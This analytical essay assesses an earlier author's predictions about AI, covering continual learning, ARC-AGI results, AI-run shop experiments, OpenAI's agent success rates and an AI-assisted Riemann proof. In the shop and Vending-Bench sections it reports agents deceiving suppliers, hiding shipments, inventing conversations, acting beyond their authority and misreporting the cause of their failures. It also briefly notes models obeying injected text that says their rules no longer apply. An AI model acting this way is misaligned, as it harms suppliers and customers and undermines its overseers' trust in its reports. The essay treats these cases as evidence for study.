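Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts Waymo's experience at 200 million autonomous miles. At 25 miles an hour, that would be 8 million hours, or 80,000 times the teenager's 100. If the teenager's fifteen years of waking life also count, at 14 hours a day, they add about 77,000 hours, and Waymo's total is only about 100 times as large. Even that overstates the gap, since many of Waymo's miles are ordinary taxi rides by cars that could already drive.

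Newman could answer that a teenager's childhood includes almost no driving, and that AI is bad at applying general experience to a new skill. But LLMs also get general experience from the large amount of text they are trained on, so a fairer test is how quickly a trained model learns something new.

Newman doubted a claim he often heard, that LLMs learn well from a few examples in the context window. If they did, he argued, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a couple of examples. Some models did well on the first version, but they still struggled with the second and third. He suspected that examples mostly help a model recall ideas from its training, though he acknowledged that unfamiliarity with pixelated images might explain some of the difficulty.

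Models have since learned to solve the second version, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% in its *Results*. The winning score in the foundation's annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

High scores do not fully rule out the memory-jogging theory, because developers can train a model on as many similar puzzles as they like. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the 2025 winner relied heavily on computer-generated examples. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, tried to avoid them by training a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. It scored 44% on the first version and 7% on the second. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that another small network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the second version's public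 leaderboard by December 2026. Much of the large models' success therefore probably comes from prior learning, as does the teenager's.

### Why the weights stay frozen

An obvious way to let a model learn on the job is to keep training it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new abruptly loses what it knew before. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* notes that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it still happens in large models.

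The cause is visible in the basic training rule. To learn new material, a program repeatedly changes the weights *w* by a small step that reduces the error on that material:

w ← w − η ∇L_new(w)

Here *L_new* is the error on the new material and *η* sets the size of the step. The rule doesn't include the error on old material. Since the same weights store many things, a change that improves performance on the new material can ruin performance on the old. The brain partly avoids this problem by dividing the work between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

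Developers can mix old data with the new, which protects old knowledge but makes each update take more computation. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this might mean training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transformer compares the result to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can make a small change but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

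More ambitious designs put a changeable memory inside the model, much as Newman proposed. Google's Titans has a small memory module that updates its weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, also from Google, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with perhaps a trillion in a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that HOPE probably just forgets a little less. Google's tests did not show whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

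Companies have other reasons to keep weights frozen. Malicious users could corrupt a model that learned from everyone it talked to, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for such a model.

### Notes in place of new weights

The main objection to Newman is that a model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. After each task, it can write a few short notes for every later session to load, and longer documents to open when needed. Anthropic's Claude Code already begins a session by reading a file of standing notes about the project. Suppose a model with a context window of one million tokens sets half of it aside for notes and adds 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) a day. The space would last 500 days, and long before then a newer model could take over the notes and tidy them. On this view, people have to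 store new facts in their neurons because they can hold so little in working memory, while a model with a huge context window can keep new facts there instead of in its weights.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has argued that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that LLMs could transform the world without continual learning.

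In August 2025, Newman doubted that the context window could handle memory and on-the-job learning for large projects. Longer windows are expensive, and people can set aside parts of their memory and recall them when needed, but LLMs at the time could not. Compaction partly addresses this by having the model summarize a conversation that gets too long and continue from the summary.

Notes still have a weakness, as the cable box example shows. If the parking problem is in the short notes, the model will see it every time, but if it is in a document on disk, the model will see it only if it looks there. Whoever wrote the notes had to guess months earlier where to put it.

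### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of memory

The third version of ARC-AGI shows how much this kind of memory can do. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%.

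In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of the problem to the test software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted such settings as fair as long as nobody designed them for the benchmark.

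ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other uses the model developer's memory features.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

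In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra has the same weights whether it uses its own notes or the memory features. The gap in scores is widest when the model does little reasoning. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with its own notes and 98.0% with the memory features. With those features and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the context window only helps a model recall what it learned in training. Astra may have seen similar games in training, but it still had to find out how each new one worked, and it did so from less experience than people needed.

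In another set-up, where Astra could run code, it built its own tools as it went. For a maze game, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. These programs work much like procedural memory stored outside the network.

### How the 2023 claim has fared

Most of Newman's complaints about the memory of 2023 systems are out of date. A model can now revise a to-do list, replace an overlong conversation with a summary, and search its own records. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did. None of this required a new long-term memory inside the network, so Newman was too pessimistic about architecture.

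Newman was more accurate about training. He had said that plugins would be useful only to the extent that models learned to use them, and that memory had to be part of the training process. OpenAI says it trains its models with the same retained reasoning and summaries they use in its products. This may be largely why these methods work so well now.

A model still receives what it learns in use as text. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model could learn by changing its weights after release. Such learning might let a model form new abstractions instead of combining old ones. The ARC-AGI games don't test whether this kind of learning matters, because they have fixed rules and a definite end, and a player can forget each game when it is over. They also don't require a player to recall a useful fact from years of company records without being prompted.

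Researchers are still trying to close this gap. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that today's models are fundamentally limited in continuous operation. A start-up called Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* calls that premise contrarian.

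## Messy real-world tasks, judgement and reliability

In an ARC-AGI game, everything that matters is on the screen, and the player either completes a level or doesn't. Office work is rarely like that. In his August 2025 Second Thoughts essay, Newman argued that this difference is one reason models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Many people had noticed that benchmark tasks have unusually tidy inputs. Newman added that their outputs are also too simple, because each answer is marked right or wrong and the task ends there.

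### What benchmarks leave out

One of the tasks in the early 2025 Am I Stronger Yet? essay is planning a child's summer. Parents don't have all the information they need in one place. Someone has to decide what to ask the other families, chase the ones who don't reply, and judge when to check something and when to assume it. There may be hundreds of constraints, and the answers arrive at different times. A benchmark could turn the task into a scheduling puzzle by listing every camp, date and age limit on one page, but software has solved puzzles like that for decades.

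Newman's example of a simplified output is code that produces the right results. A benchmark would mark it correct, but it might be needlessly long or duplicate code elsewhere in the program. He thought a program maintained mostly by AI could become a bloated mess over time, or could end up in better order than any human team would keep it, since an AI doesn't tire of writing tests. Short tasks reveal little about which outcome to expect. As far as Newman knew, Microsoft and OpenAI had tested Bing Chat only in short, functional conversations before a New York Times reporter had a long one, in which the chatbot tried to break up his marriage.

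Some benchmarks have more obvious faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. A faulty test can reject good code as well as accept bad code, so these flaws don't always inflate models' scores.

### Bigtable or Drive

Newman's best example of judgement, from his 2023 Second Thoughts essay, is his team's choice among 14 storage systems. After Google bought Writely, the team needed somewhere to keep its documents and narrowed the options to two.

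The Google Drive team offered the storage system it was building. Docs and Drive would obviously have to work together one day, and the system already had functions for managing files. But it couldn't keep a detailed history of each document's revisions, which Writely needed, and Google had spent years on Drive without releasing anything. The alternative was Bigtable, a database that much of Google already used. Newman's team would have to build file management on top of it, and colleagues said it was slow and unreliable.

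Newman spent weeks reading design documents and talking to the people who built and used each system. Some of them were biased towards their own work, and others didn't understand what Writely needed. His team chose Bigtable. The bad stories about it turned out to be mostly out of date, but Google never released that version of Drive.

A decision like this also takes metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Newman had to recognise how much he didn't know about the two systems and decide when he had asked enough questions. In August 2025 he saw a small failure of metacognition in ChatGPT, which had just begun to choose whether a question needed long reasoning. Many users reported that it often chose wrongly. Newman wrote that models could solve doctoral-level problems but couldn't reliably identify which questions needed more thought.

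Those weeks of reading would have been too long to paste into a chat with GPT-4. Length would be much less of an obstacle now, since a context window of a million tokens can hold many design documents. Scoring the answer would still be hard, because it took years to become clear that Bigtable was the right choice, and one good outcome can be luck. The people at Newman's dinner discussion knew of no benchmark that tested judgement.

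### When small errors add up

An agent with good judgement is still of little use if it can't do simple things reliably. In 2023, GPT-4 made up prime numbers and repeated mistakes that a user had just pointed out. It also couldn't reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text. A user could type that the rule against hate speech no longer applied, and the model might comply. Newman thought companies would have to fix this before they could widely use AI employees. The problem is worse for an agent that reads email and web pages, because strangers wrote much of that text.

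A simple calculation, which is not Newman's, shows why rare errors matter in long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of finishing, the agent would need to get 99.99% of steps right.

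If the agent finds and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Reasoning models often correct themselves. But the calculation also assumes that errors occur at random, which is too optimistic when other people can choose what the agent sees. A dishonest customer will look for the one request in a hundred that works, and then repeat it.

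### A shop, a merchandise store and Minesweeper

In his Second Thoughts essay on GPT-5, Newman cited three experiments as evidence from outside benchmarks. In the longest, in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers.

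Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it set prices without checking costs, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let employees talk it into discounts and free goods. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up 99% of the customers. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Around the end of March it made up a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

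The other two experiments come from AI Village, a project in which several leading models work towards set goals and exchange messages with each other and a human audience. When the goal was to open a merchandise store, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks reporting software bugs. The organisers found that most of these were its own misplaced clicks, though it did have one real technical problem. It also emailed a helpdesk and ignored the reply. The organisers eventually stepped in to help.

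GPT-5 had five days, at three hours a day, to complete as many games as possible. It chose Minesweeper, where its moves were probably no better than random, and never came close to winning. It also spent a day and a half writing a spreadsheet to track the agents' scores and trying to share it with the others, but put little useful data in it.

Newman concluded from these results that robust real-world ability was "still years away". Three experiments that each ran once are weak evidence for that, and the model used in the shop experiment was more than six months old when he wrote. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI Village seemed to have tested plain GPT-5 and not its much stronger reasoning versions. But the organisers quoted a summary of GPT-5's chain of thought, so it must have been doing at least some reasoning.

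Poor vision explains some of the failures. GPT-5 apparently couldn't read the Minesweeper board, and Gemini couldn't click accurately. Newman expected developers to solve such narrow problems. But poor vision doesn't explain why GPT-5 kept playing a game it couldn't see or why Gemini kept blaming the software, and it had nothing to do with the discounts. These failures of metacognition and memory support Newman's conclusion better than the lost games do.

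### What happened to the shop

By the end of 2025, the shop was making money in most weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes this second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had changed much more than the model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and compare prices in a web browser. Anthropic also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before making an offer, which was one of the most effective changes. The employees had also grown tired of pressing it for deals.

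Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better models. Some of the failures that Newman blamed on the model were probably due to a lack of ordinary business tools, such as a record of costs, without which a human shopkeeper would also sell things at a loss.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the worker will miss many of them, which limits how much error correction can help on long tasks.

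Both agents were still naive. They were ready to agree on a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. It also believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because it trains its models to be helpful, so they do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

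Newer models do well in a simulation of the same kind of business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol started with $500 and finished with an average of $14,428 over six runs. That profit is almost 28 times the starting money. Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test, turning $100,000 into $1 million of profit, requires only ten times.

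The simulation also illustrates Newman's complaint about outputs. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The score counts only the money, but real suppliers might respond by stopping deliveries or going to court.

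A real shop run by an AI agent has done much worse. Andon Labs opened it in San Francisco in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. That September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a report by the news site SFGate, which found no customers, nothing useful on sale and a business losing money fast. Plenty of new shops with human managers lose money too, and this one opened with an older model than those in the September simulation. Even so, success in the simulation is not enough to show that a model can run a shop.

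### Inside OpenAI

Evidence from a single shop is thin, but OpenAI has data on a large amount of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

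| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate how much the agents improved.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. This partly conflicts with the idea that AI is good at tidy problems and bad at messy ones, since code is relatively easy to test, while noticing that a project is going wrong was part of what Newman called proactive judgement in 2023. Serving code may be harder to write because it has to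 work within a large existing system. Monitoring may also be easier than it sounds if most runs have no problems, or if the problems look alike.

Naam sees these numbers as evidence that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Besides the 33-fold gap he found at OpenAI, he calculated that benchmark-based time horizons are 41 times as long as the one Google measured internally. Part of the OpenAI gap may come from how the company defines success. It counts a task as a failure if a researcher steps in to save time, even if the agent would have finished it.

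An agent can also be very useful without finishing most tasks alone. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Newman's argument that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do unaided has held up well, but the scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is, since they can overstate or understate it.

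### The Riemann hypothesis and a weekend in Boston

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This made the first half of Jack Morris's joke about the hypothesis and a trip to Boston come true. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next day.

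The trip is harder to judge, because Morris wanted AI to plan it reliably. Newman wrote in August 2025 that GPT-5 could research a city's attractions and plan an itinerary around a person's interests, so AI could plan a trip of some kind well before it proved the hypothesis. It is hard to tell from one good itinerary how often bookings go wrong, and Newman said in the same essay that agents could book a flight, but not yet very reliably.

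The proof is a better test of a disagreement about what mathematics requires. The mathematician who thought a human proof would take most of the abilities on Newman's list also contrasted research problems, which may need ideas that nobody has had yet, with exam questions, whose writers already know the solutions. Fermat, for example, could hardly have known in the 1600s what mathematicians would eventually use to prove his last theorem.

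In August 2025, Newman suspected that AI models mostly solved the very hard math problems in FrontierMath by recalling an obscure theorem that made the problem easy, or by grinding out a long answer by brute force. He doubted that it would be a short step from there to solving problems with insight, though he admitted his doubt might be wishful thinking.

Recall alone can't explain the new proof, because there was no existing proof to remember. It is less clear how much of the judgement was Claude's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another that seemed to offer a way to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person made at least some of the decisions about direction,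 and Claude contributed something that looks like insight.

The length of the proof is weak evidence of brute force. Lean code has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, and a long write-up can rest on a short idea. People also grind away at problems. Newman says that some of his own large software projects never had an "aha" moment, and that he just kept working until there was nothing left to do.

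There is more support for his other worry, that mathematicians might still have to do the real work if AI proofs didn't provide the insights that make up much of a proof's value. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

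Newman also asked whether a model with judgement and insight in mathematics would have a head start in messier fields. The proof isn't enough to answer that, partly because Lean keeps errors from accumulating. If Claude had written 17 million lines with an average of one random mistake per million and no checker, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. With Lean, it could find each faulty step and try again. An agent that runs a shop or plans a weekend away has no such checker, and may not learn of a mistake until a customer or traveller complains.
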